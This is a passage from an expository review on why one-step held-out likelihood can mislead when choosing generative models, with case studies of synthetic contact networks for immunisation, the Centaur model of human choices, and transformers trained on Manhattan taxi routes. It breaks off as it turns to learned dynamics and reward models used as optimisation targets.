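The data came from five large networks: one of emails, two of scientific co-authors, one of trust between software developers and one of Facebook friends. Mao and colleagues took thousands of neighbourhoods from each network, each made up of a person, their contacts and their contacts' contacts. Every model then generated 1,000 synthetic networks for each of the five sources.

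On both the real and the synthetic networks, they immunised 5%, 10% or 15% of people according to each of eight rules and simulated SIR epidemics among the rest. On the real networks, the best rules were betweenness, PageRank and leverage, and the worst was k-shell. This is what remained of the real neighbourhoods in one co-authorship network after they immunised 10% of people:

| Rule | Immunise people who… | Largest connected group | Largest eigenvalue | Modularity |
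|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | lie on many shortest paths | 240 | 29.6 | 0.65 |
| PageRank | a random walker visits often | 242 | 28.4 | 0.66 |
| Leverage | have more contacts than their contacts do | 245 | 28.0 | 0.66 |
| Closeness | are few steps from everyone else | 249 | 28.6 | 0.66 |
| Degree | have the most contacts | 251 | 23.4 | 0.69 |
| Eigenvector | have well-connected contacts | 256 | 26.0 | 0.64 |
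| K-shell | belong to the dense core | 263 | 28.9 | 0.58 |
| Collective influence | have many contacts and are two steps from others who do | 264 | 34.6 | 0.55 |

Mao and colleagues suggest that good rules leave a small connected group, a small eigenvalue and high modularity. In these averages, the size of the connected group is the best guide, since the three best rules leave the three smallest groups. The eigenvalue is a poor guide. Immunising by degree reduces it the most but isn't among the three best rules, and betweenness leaves a higher eigenvalue than k-shell. This is probably because the eigenvalue determines whether an epidemic can take off. With eigenvalues between 23 and 35, the threshold is about 0.03 to 0.04, and the simulated diseases had ratios of 0.2 to 0.6. They would spread under any of the rules, so the number of people they could reach mattered more.

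SparseDiff and EDGE produced the networks that most resembled the real ones, and they also ranked the rules most accurately. SparseDiff identified the three best rules and the two worst, and its outbreak sizes were the most accurate. GraphRNN's networks were too large and sparse, and GGSD's were too small. The configuration model copied the real degrees exactly, but its networks had too little clustering and modularity, and it ranked the rules inaccurately. EDGE also works from real degrees but ranked the rules better, which suggests that structure other than degree matters when choosing a rule.

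Forecasting an epidemic and choosing whom to immunise depend on different features of the network, so this result is compatible with Ahmad and Xu's finding that their degree model matched epidemic curves almost as well as their best model. Suppose a school has two classes of 20, and everyone has met all their classmates. Nina, who is in neither class, has met two pupils from each and is the only link between them. A very infectious disease would reach all 41 people. It would also reach nearly everyone in a network from the configuration model, where contacts are random, so the forecast would be about right.

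Suppose the school has one dose of vaccine. In the real network, immunising Nina confines an outbreak to one class of 20, while immunising one of the pupils with the most contacts leaves up to 40 people at risk. In the configuration model's network, Nina is just someone with four contacts, so she looks like the worst choice. *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure* (Salathé and Jones, 2010) reports the same pattern in simulations. When communities were strong, immunising people who bridged them worked better than immunising those with the most contacts.

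There are three reasons to be cautious about applying Mao and colleagues' results to a real outbreak. Their networks record emails, co-authorship, trust and online friendship, which can all link people who have never met in person. The neural generators trained on about 2,700 to 19,600 neighbourhoods per source, whereas an officer may have data from only one school. Mao and colleagues also compared the synthetic networks with the same neighbourhoods they had used for training, so a generator that memorised those neighbourhoods would do very well on both resemblance and ranking but might be no help with a new population.

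Even a model with the right structure can understate the differences that a policy choice depends on. Hod and colleagues generated their "real" network from an ERGM, then fitted an ERGM with the same features to it. The fitted model reproduced the network's average structure and the overall effect of a test-and-treat programme, but the programme's effects on different age and racial groups differed less in the model than on the original network. Some of the original differences may have been chance features of that one network. If they were real, an officer relying on the fitted model would lack information needed to decide which group to test first.

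## A language model that predicts and simulates human choices

Studies of contact networks rarely report both a held-out likelihood and a simulation test for the same model. Psychologists have done both for Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people's choices in experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to predict a participant's next choice and to simulate whole participants. A psychologist could then try an experiment on simulated participants before paying real ones, for instance to work out how many she needs to recruit. This works only if the simulated participants behave like real ones over an entire session, and the evidence on this is mixed.

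### How Centaur was trained and scored

Binz and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. A typical transcript explains which keys the participant can press, then lists each key press and the points it earned. They trained the model only to give high probability to the participants' responses, not to predict the rest of the text.

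They kept back 10% of the participants in each experiment and measured the NLL per choice on those people. Before each prediction Centaur saw the participant's real choices so far, so this is one-step prediction. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised models, which are sets of equations that psychologists have designed for one kind of experiment. They also tried experiments that were not in Psych-101:

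| Held-out test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 64% would have an NLL of about 0.44. The equivalent probability is 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. With three slot machines, the specialised model did only slightly better than random guessing, which scores 1.10.

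Centaur beat the specialised model in all but two of the 32 kinds of experiment that had one, according to the full table in the preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), *Centaur*. Binz and colleagues write that there was only one exception. The two in the table are a grammar task, where the gap is small, and the horizon task, where the specialised model scored 0.360 and Centaur 0.403 (lower is better). Two research teams later disagreed about Centaur's simulations of the horizon task.

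### The developers' own simulations

In the horizon task, a participant chooses between two slot machines with different average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the participant then gets either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine makes sense with six choices left, because the participant can use what they learn, but with one choice left they should take the machine that looks best. People do explore more when they have six choices, which psychologists call the horizon effect.

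Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on this task in free-running mode, adding the model's own choices to the transcript instead of a person's. It averaged 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and a statistical test supported a true difference of under 3 points. They also estimated an information bonus, which measures how strongly a player favours the machine they know less about, and found similar levels in Centaur and in people.

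The other sequential test was the two-step task, in which a participant picks a spaceship that usually, but not always, flies to a particular planet, and then looks for treasure there. Suppose the ship flies to a planet it rarely visits and the participant finds treasure. Someone who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will pick the same ship again. Someone who thinks about the routes will pick the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people mostly use the first strategy, some mostly use the second, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants varied in the same way, which is a harder test than matching the average person.

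Binz and colleagues conclude that Centaur can generate meaningful free-running behaviour. Centaur has a good likelihood on the two-step task, but so do some language models that were not trained on it. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other models a description of the task's structure and found that some fitted people's choices about as well. A psychologist therefore could not use likelihood alone to decide which of these models to simulate with.

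### A rule that predicts well and never adapts

A model can predict choices well and still produce useless simulations. One simple example is the repetition model, in which a person repeats their last choice with some fixed probability and otherwise switches, regardless of rewards.

Suppose Mia plays two slot machines for 20 trials. Machine A pays out 80% of the time and machine B 20%, but after trial 10 the odds swap without warning. Psychologists call this a reversal task. She plays as follows, with 1 for a payout and 0 for none:

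| Trials | Machine chosen | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | A A A A A A A A A A | 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 |
| 11–20 | A A A B B B B B B B | 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |

After her first choice, Mia repeats herself 18 times and switches once. The best repetition probability is therefore 18/19, and the NLL per choice is

−[18 × log(18/19) + log(1/19)] / 19 = 0.21

The single switch costs the model 2.94, but each of the 18 repeats costs only 0.05. Guessing at random would score 0.69.

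A competing model, win-stay-lose-shift, tends to repeat a choice that was rewarded and change after one that wasn't. It matches only 14 of Mia's 19 choices, because she usually repeats her choice after a single loss. Its best NLL is 0.58, far worse than the repetition model's.

The result is the opposite in free-running simulation. The repetition model starts on a random machine and stays there for 19 choices on average, whether or not the machine pays. Over many runs, it chooses A half the time both before and after the odds swap. Win-stay-lose-shift is much less consistent than Mia, but it adapts to the swap, choosing A 64% of the time before it and 36% soon after.

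Holding out other participants would not expose the problem, because the repetition model would also predict well for anyone who switches once in 20 trials. In one-step prediction, the model is wrong only on the trial where Mia switches. On the next trial, her real choice is in the history, so the model predicts correctly again.

Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin made this argument in *The importance of falsification in computational cognitive modeling* (2017). Wilson and Collins describe the 2017 paper's example in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (2019). In it, a repetition model fitted a simulated learner better than win-stay-lose-shift did but could not reproduce the reversal. Wilson and Collins would discard the repetition model, but they also treat its better fit as a warning that win-stay-lose-shift is missing something important and that a better model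 probably exists.

Another example uses an artificial learner that can't see the picture on the screen and only learns which button is rewarded most often. A model that does use the picture assigns higher likelihood to this learner's choices than to those of a learner of its own kind, because the blind learner behaves less randomly. But when the fitted model simulates choices on its own, it learns the task much better than the blind learner did.

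### Centaur on three tasks

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur has the same weakness. They scored its one-step predictions on three tasks, then let it generate its own choices on the same tasks, and compared the results with those of Llama and specialised models.

**Reversal learning.** The task had 100 trials, with the odds swapping after trial 50. Namazova and colleagues generated the choices to be predicted from a Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard model of learning from reward. It keeps an estimated value V for each machine and updates it after each payout r:

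V ← V + 0.5 × (r − V)

The larger the gap between the two values, the more likely the learner is to choose the machine with the higher value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.2, it chooses that machine 82% of the time. After one unrewarded choice of that machine, the value of 0.8 falls to 0.4 and the probability falls to 62%. After a second, both values are 0.2 and it chooses each machine half the time, so this learner adapts within a few trials.

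Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than Llama did. In 32 free runs, however, Centaur's reversal was weak, while Llama's was closer to the learner's. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the first machine to the end, as the repetition model might. In others, its choices stayed close to an even split, as if made at random.

The better predictor seems clearly worse at simulation here, but the comparison did not involve people. Centaur's training data came from humans, who may be slower to change than this learner. Binz and colleagues' Rescorla-Wagner model has a term for repeating the last choice, but Namazova and colleagues removed it when they simplified the model. A somewhat weaker reversal could therefore be closer to human behavior, although it would be unusual for a person to stay for 50 trials with a machine that paid only 20% of the time.

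Llama's poor likelihood may also have little to do with how it chooses among the valid answers. Namazova and colleagues calculated each language model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, so any probability Llama gave to words that weren't valid answers lowered its likelihood. A model that puts 10% of its probability on such words loses 0.105 in log-likelihood per choice, even if it divides the rest perfectly. Training on Psych-101 would teach a model to avoid this without teaching it anything about reversals.

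For the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues used data from the original study, with 31 participants. They fitted the specialised model to 25 of them and scored all the models on the other six. Centaur predicted about as well as the specialised model. The researchers then simulated one participant for each of the 31 sessions and plotted how often each model chose the better machine. People's choices differed between the two horizons and improved over the six free choices. Centaur's simulated choices did not show either effect to a comparable degree.

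The predictive comparison uses only six people. Each made 1,120 free choices, so the scores are precise for those six, but another six might rank the models differently. The simulation result is more reliable because it uses all 31 sessions. Namazova and colleagues describe the task as part of Centaur's training set but don't say whether the six test participants were among the people it was trained on. If they were, Centaur's predictive score is partly in-sample.

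In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants match cards by colour, shape or number. They have to work out which rule applies from feedback, and the rule changes from time to time. Psych-101 does not include this test. Namazova and colleagues had data from 375 students and held out 20% of them.

Centaur predicted these students' choices worse than the specialised model did, and its simulations were worse too. They more often stuck with a rule after negative feedback and more often abandoned a rule that was working. A psychologist who used held-out likelihood to choose between the two models would have picked the specialised one and got the better simulations.

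The three tasks together suggest that a poor held-out score is a good reason not to use Centaur as a simulated participant, but that a good score does not by itself justify using it. Three tasks are too few to establish how often held-out likelihood and simulation accuracy disagree.

### What Centaur may be relying on

Centaur might predict well by continuing patterns in a person's earlier choices, without using the instructions much. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested this by removing crucial information about the task from the prompt. Centaur still generally predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. Bowers and colleagues (2025) report in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment.

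This would explain why its simulations are weaker than its predictions. When a real participant notices that the odds have changed and starts choosing the other machine, those choices appear in Centaur's transcript, and it can continue the new pattern. In a free run, no participant starts the new pattern, so Centaur has to switch on the basis of the payouts alone. If it has just chosen machine A 30 times in a row, the pattern in its transcript favors choosing A again.

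This matters most to a psychologist when the experiment is new. If she wants to know whether people will explore more with six choices left than with one, she needs simulated participants whose behavior depends on how many choices are left. A model that mostly continues earlier choices would miss this effect, and she might not be able to tell from its likelihood on existing experiments.

### Why the two teams disagree about the horizon task

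Binz and colleagues found that Centaur played the horizon task like a person. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't, but they measured something different, so both findings could be right.

Binz and colleagues compared average reward, which doesn't depend on when a player makes the good choices. Suppose one player picks the better machine on 60%, 66%, 70%, 73%, 75% and 76% of their six free choices, and another picks it 70% of the time throughout. Both average 70%, so they earn about the same, but only the first improves with experience, which is the pattern Namazova and colleagues were looking for.

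The test of equal reward was also lenient. It allowed a difference of 3 points, and the standard deviation among people was 2.9, so a player who scored at about the 85th percentile could count as equivalent to the average participant.

The information bonus is closer to what the task was designed to measure, but Binz and colleagues report its overall level, not how it changes with the number of choices left. A player who favoured the unfamiliar machine equally in both conditions could have a typical bonus and no horizon effect.

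The data may also differ. Psych-101 contains several horizon experiments, and Namazova and colleagues simulated only the original one. Running both sets of measurements on the same simulated sessions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. This would require Centaur and the code for Namazova and colleagues' analysis, and both are public. Binz advised Namazova and colleagues on how to use and evaluate Centaur, but he and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply.

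Even in that comparison, Centaur would be reading a text version of each experiment, while most of the participants did the original, often with images and time limits. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out this difference in *Not Even Wrong*. Nobody had given people the text version to see whether they behave the same way.

### Later tests of simulated participants

Other language models show more clearly how average reward can hide unusual behaviour. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested general-purpose models on 100 choices between two options that each gave a reward 25% of the time. Since the options were equally good, people and models all earned about 25 rewards. But with the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched options after only 3% of unrewarded choices.

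Averaging over runs also hid the problem and made the simulation look excellent. With more random settings, Gemini chose each option exactly half the time on average, almost the same as people. But the standard deviation was 0.36 between runs, compared with 0.18 between people, so many individual runs strongly favoured one option.

A model can also be too good at a task to simulate people, and its likelihood can reveal this. *CogJev* (2026) includes a planning task in which players can uncover payoffs on a branching map before choosing a route. The language model Qwen uncovered almost everything and earned 17.40 points, close to the 17.55 available to a player who uncovers everything. But its NLL on people's choices was 2.464, much worse than the 1.634 from random guessing.

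On card sorting, which model was most accurate depended on how the researchers turned probabilities into choices. Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur, predicted people best among the open models, though its NLL of 1.344 was barely better than the 1.386 of random guessing. A model called Nox predicted people worse than guessing but sorted the cards most accurately, at 32.1%. When the models instead always took their most probable valid option, Minitaur was the most accurate, at 34.3%. One-step likelihood is the same under either setting, so a psychologist can't use it to choose between them for a simulation.

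Specialised models can also fail in free-running simulation. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) fitted several such models to the choices of people and language models in a game where a worker decides whether to work or shirk. For each group, the researchers chose the model that fitted best among the candidates, which could still fit poorly. They then ran it freely and checked how often it chose to work, how often it switched choices and how much it earned. For people, the chosen model reproduced all three closely. For DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 with ordinary prompts, the chosen model was a simple reward learner, and it generally failed to reproduce their behaviour.

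Testing a product only on simulated people can also make it look better than it is. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) tested software that infers a person's preferred writing style from their edits. The simulated participants exaggerated their edits, so their preferences were easier to infer than real people's.

Despite these results, researchers still often judge new models of this kind by one-step likelihood. For example, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests smaller relatives of Centaur on 15 experiments that aren't in Psych-101 and measures how much their NLL improves on random guessing. This is a demanding test of prediction, but it doesn't involve free-running simulation.

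Researchers can instead choose a model by its simulation error on earlier experiments. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) used this method to choose the descriptions of people in a language model's prompt. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, simulations became more accurate when the prompt described how people withdraw after others behave badly, but less accurate when it described their tendency to make commitments or give rewards, although both kinds of description came from the research literature. The descriptions that worked best in the earlier experiments also improved simulations of different people playing under new rules.

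## Transformers that predict taxi routes

Directions through a city are easier to check than the behavior of Centaur's simulated participants, because each turn either follows a real street or doesn't, while no rule determines what a person should do next. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan. The predicted turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, but two of the three models failed more than 90% of rides when one turn in ten was a forced detour.

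They concluded that the models were very far from having learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) later examined the activations inside the most robust of these models and found an accurate map, which the model sometimes failed to use on long rides.

### One turn at a time

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training example lists an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions such as N or SW, and a marker for the end of the ride. Vafa and colleagues had real pickup and drop-off points but not the routes between them, so they generated routes in three ways:

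- **Shortest paths:** the shortest route for each real ride, giving 2.9 million routes.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** the shortest routes after adding random traffic delays to the streets, giving 31 million.
- **Random walks:** up to 100 random legal turns from a random starting point, giving 91 million.

They trained a model with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion on each set, then kept whichever did better on held-out data. The small model did better on shortest paths, and the large one did better on the other two sets.

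The next-token test gives a model the true turns so far on a held-out route and checks whether its most probable next turn is legal. The test measures one-step prediction, but its score isn't a likelihood, because it ignores the probabilities the model gives to all other turns. All three models scored almost 100%.

A model can pass such a test without keeping track of anything. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

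### Tests on longer stretches of route

The compression test uses two different routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one is also legal after the other. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations from the model after one route. The pair of routes passes only if the model gives every turn in those continuations a probability above 1% after the other route.

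This is a strict test. If the continuations average 50 turns, 1,500 turns have to pass for each pair. If each turn independently had a 99.9% chance of passing, the model would still fail 78% of pairs. The random-walk model scored 50% on full continuations but 100% when Vafa and colleagues checked only one turn ahead. The score also depends on the 1% cutoff. The same model scored 16% with a cutoff of 10% and 99% with a cutoff of one in a million, but at the lower cutoff it accepted many illegal routes.

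The distinction test compares pairs of routes that end in different places or have different destinations, so some continuations are legal after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts only after the route where they are legal. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's output that match real differences on the map.

For the detour test, the model generates a whole ride, but at each turn there is a fixed chance that the researchers replace its choice with another legal turn. The replacement is either random or adversarial, meaning the legal turn the model considers least likely. The destination always remains reachable. These are the results by training set:

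| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token test | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction: recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
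| Valid rides, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Valid rides, 75% adversarial detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |

A taxi company could use the shortest-path model for months without noticing a problem, since 97% of the model's routes are the shortest possible. But if drivers left the suggested route at one turn in ten, most rides would fail. The next-token test doesn't reveal this weakness or favor the random-walk model.

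Held-out likelihood might have ranked the models in the wrong order. The next turn on a shortest path is almost fixed by the map and destination, so a good model's NLL can be close to zero. On a random walk, even a perfect model has an NLL of about 0.69 at an intersection with two equally likely exits. If the company scored each model on held-out routes of its own kind, the shortest-path model would probably score much better. Vafa and colleagues don't report these likelihoods.

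Two models of the board game Othello did about equally well on the next-token test, but, as with the taxis, the one trained on less purposeful data coped far better with disturbances. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the model trained on synthetic games still produced valid games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the model trained on championship games. Their compression scores were 0.98 and 0.00, respectively.

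Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's output. They kept the real intersections, generated 6,400 rides between random pairs of them, and added a false street wherever a ride took a turn that doesn't exist. The random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. To see whether occasional errors could explain these streets, they took correct routes and changed one turn in some of them, so that the number of wrong routes matched the model's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's implied map was incoherent.

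### Training models to look further ahead

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tried to improve the models by adding a second training task, next-latent prediction. After each turn, a transformer computes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from which it predicts the next turn. In the added task, a small extra network predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the next turn. This pushes the transformer to put everything relevant about the ride so far into the current state.

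They compared it with ordinary training and two versions of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future turns from the current state. The joint version predicts each future turn using the true turns before it. All four models trained on random walks:

| Training method | Next-token test | Valid rides | Compression | Valid rides, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
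| Ordinary | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next-latent | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The next-token test doesn't distinguish the models, even though detours cause three times as many failures with ordinary training as with next-latent prediction. Compression scores don't reliably predict performance on detours either. Ordinary and multi-token training have nearly equal compression scores but differ by ten points on detours. The joint method has by far the worst compression score but handles detours about as well as ordinary training.

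The 85% for ordinary training is higher than the 74% in the original study, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Teoh and colleagues used a model with the same number of layers but 88 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, trained it on the data six times instead of once, and tested it only on pairs whose shortest route was at most 50 turns instead of 100. They shortened the rides so that failures would be more likely to come from a faulty map than from difficulty planning a long route.

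In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that multi-token prediction can encourage illegal turns. If the training data contain only the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, a model trained to predict two steps ahead learns that C and D both lead to E. In a small linear model, this also strengthened the step from A to D, which never appears in the data. On an artificial random graph, predicting four steps ahead instead of one lowered the total probability the model assigned to legal moves from 99.5% to 98.5%.

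Their remedy, latent semantic enhancement, trains the model's predictions about later steps to match the hidden states it computes after seeing the true steps in between. It raised the probability of legal moves on that graph to 99.0%. They then tested the methods on the taxi data with shortest-path routes and random detours at only 1% of turns:

| Training method | Valid rides, no detours | Compression | Valid rides, 1% random detours |
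|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 0.108 | 69.2% |
| Multi-token, 4 turns | 99.7% | 0.119 | 70.8% |
| Multi-token, 8 turns | 99.5% | 0.114 | 71.6% |
| Enhanced, 4 turns | 99.7% | 0.135 | 72.7% |
| Enhanced, 8 turns | 99.8% | 0.143 | 73.3% |

These gains are small. Each detour score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the improvement from multi-token prediction alone could be due to chance, and the best method's lead of 4.1 points is only about twice the standard error of that difference. The choice of training routes matters far more. In the original study, the model trained on random walks completed 99% of rides at the same detour rate.

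### Looking for the map inside the model

Beckmann and colleagues studied the 1.5-billion-parameter random-walk model. At each turn, one layer of the model produces 1,600 numbers. They averaged these numbers over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave each intersection its own direction in a 1,600-dimensional space. On held-out rides, the closest direction correctly identified the taxi's current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

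To test whether the model uses the location that can be read from its activations, the researchers edited the activations to represent a different location. Suppose a taxi is one turn west of its destination. They subtracted the activation direction for its real intersection and added the one for an intersection just south of the destination. If the model uses the location, it should now choose north instead of east. It made the choice that matched the edited location in 93% of 200 such tests, compared with none without the edit and 8% when the edit used a random intersection. In a larger set of tests, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of intersections and more than half the time for 94%.

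The activations also encode the streets. A linear formula, fitted at other intersections, predicted where a given legal turn would lead with 89.2% accuracy. Another set of activations indicates the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed these activations, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of long rides that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. A test that checks only whether turns are legal would miss this failure almost completely.

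### How an accurate map produces illegal turns

The random walks used for training can last up to 100 moves, but they wander so much that half of them end within about 9 moves of where they began. The test rides used to draw the incoherent map connect points a median of 32 moves apart. The model reached the destination on 81% of these rides and made an illegal move on 8.5%. Over rides of nearly 100 turns, an error rate of about one turn in a thousand would produce about that share of rides with an illegal move.

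Most of the errors occur in situations that the training data hardly cover. Beckmann and colleagues looked at moments when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These make up 0.1% of moments on ordinary held-out rides and 5.4% on the long test rides, but they account for 57% of the illegal moves. A held-out set drawn the same way as the training data would therefore contain almost none of the cases that produce most of the errors.

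They attribute most of the illegal moves to how the model stores positions. More than 4,500 directions can't all be at right angles in 1,600 dimensions, so a signal for one intersection partly activates the directions for others. For example, if a neighbouring direction picks up two thirds of the signal, a true signal of 400 produces about 267 in the neighbour, a gap of 133. If the true signal weakens to 150, the gap is only 50, and noise in the activations can make the wrong intersection's signal stronger. In the model, the signal weakens sharply when the taxi is late in a ride and still far from its destination, and noise grows as the ride goes on.

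Many such mistakes do no immediate harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. If the model confuses two corners that both allow only north and east, its next turn is still legal, and it can often recover using its record of earlier positions. This makes rides more reliable, but it also prevents the next-token test from detecting many position errors.

In 53% of the illegal moves on the long rides, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal. In another 24%, the correct intersection had the strongest signal, but the signals for wrong ones still made an illegal turn more likely. A further 16% happened while a separate signal to abandon the ride was active. Nearly all the rest were very improbable turns that came up because the researchers sampled each turn at random from the model's probabilities.

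Detours cause the same problem. With adversarial detours at 75% of turns, 25.6% of rides contained an illegal move, about 64% reached the destination, and the rest stopped in the wrong place. A single forced turn didn't noticeably weaken the position signal, but repeated ones keep the taxi far from its destination until late in the ride, where the signal is weak.

The compression test may also measure something other than what its designers intended, because its score seems to depend largely on how hard the continuation is. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both routes identified the correct shared intersection. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. A bad model can also score fairly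 well, because it can give the same wrong continuations after both routes. Early in one training run, compression was 0.40 although only 1.8% of long rides avoided illegal moves.

The strongest evidence for their explanation is a repair. After every turn, they added the direction for the taxi's true intersection to the activations:

| Test | Original model | With position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
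| Long rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The repair prevents about two thirds of the illegal rides in the first test, which strongly suggests that the model has a usable map. But it prevents only about a quarter of the failures with detours, so either the repair is incomplete or the model also has problems other than position tracking.

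### Which models have a map

Beckmann and colleagues applied their measurements to the other original models and to two of the models from Teoh and colleagues. The detours here are adversarial, at 75% of turns:

| Training | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection predicted correctly | Long rides with no illegal move | Detour rides completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
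| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small model, next-latent | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The models trained on shortest paths and noisy shortest paths don't appear to have an accurate map, so the defence applies only to models trained on random walks. The exact figures depend on the method, since a trained probe recovers the current intersection from the shortest-path model much more accurately than averaging does. But edits based on that probe usually did not change the model's next turn correctly.

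The small random-walk model completes more detours than the large one, although its map is no better on most measures. Its position signal indicates the wrong intersection about a third as often as the large model's does, perhaps because the small model trained on the same routes six times. Teoh and colleagues found that next-latent prediction beat ordinary training by ten points with random detours and shorter rides. On this harder test, the advantage shrinks to one point.

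A measure of legal turns can stop being informative early in training, as checkpoints from one run of the small model show. After 10,000 steps, the activations already specified exactly which turns were legal at 99.4% of intersections, but only 48.5% of long rides avoided illegal moves. By 300,000 steps, 95% of long rides avoided them, although the share of intersections where the activations specified the legal turns had fallen slightly, to 98.8%. The share of intersections that could be identified reliably was a much better guide to the improvement, rising from 71% to almost 100% over the same period.

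### Missing map or failure to use it

Both teams agree that a model can score almost perfectly one turn at a time and still fail on long or disturbed rides. Both also found that training on random walks produces much more reliable models than training on shortest paths. They disagree about why the random-walk model fails.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having learned a map. Vafa and colleagues define it by output, so a model has recovered the map only if the routes it accepts are exactly the legal ones. They already knew that a probe could read the taxi's location from the random-walk model with 99% accuracy but didn't consider that enough. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether the activations represent the intersections and streets and whether the model uses those representations. A model can meet this second definition even if the routes it accepts are not exactly the legal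 ones.

The remaining question, whether the errors come from unfamiliar conditions, is factual. Vafa and colleagues recognised that their map used unusual pairs of points, so they drew another with pairs like those in training. More than 95% of these rides were valid, but the errors still made the map incoherent. This counts against explaining the errors by long rides alone, although the second map used 50,000 rides, so even a 1% failure rate would produce 500 faulty ones. The comparison with artificial errors is not decisive either, because it changed only one turn per faulty route, whereas a model that is tracking the wrong position may make several bad turns in a row.

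The right remedy depends on the cause. If the model has a map but loses its position, the taxi company could add long rides to the training data or keep supplying the taxi's true location. If the map is missing, as it seems to be in the shortest-path model, the location alone wouldn't help much, and the company would need more varied routes. Researchers could test the two explanations by redrawing the map from ordinary short rides, with and without the position repair. If the false streets remained after the repair, lost position could not fully explain them.

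## Learned models used as targets of optimisation

The taxi models generated routes one turn at a time, with no search for the route they scored highest. Many AI systems do search a learned model for the option it scores highest. A robot's planner tries thousands of action sequences in a model of the world and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. A company training a chatbot adjusts it until its answers score well on a reward model, which is trained to rate answers. Researchers usually fit both kinds of model by maximising likelihood and evaluate them on held-out data.

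Held-out scores are good at identifying very bad models of both kinds. They are a much weaker guide among reasonably good models, partly because a search tends to find the cases where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

### Two objectives that don't match

In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns from experience how its actions change the world, then uses this dynamics model to choose actions that earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the two stages have different goals:

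Training: choose θ to maximise Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

Control: choose the actions a to maximise E[Σ r(s, a)]

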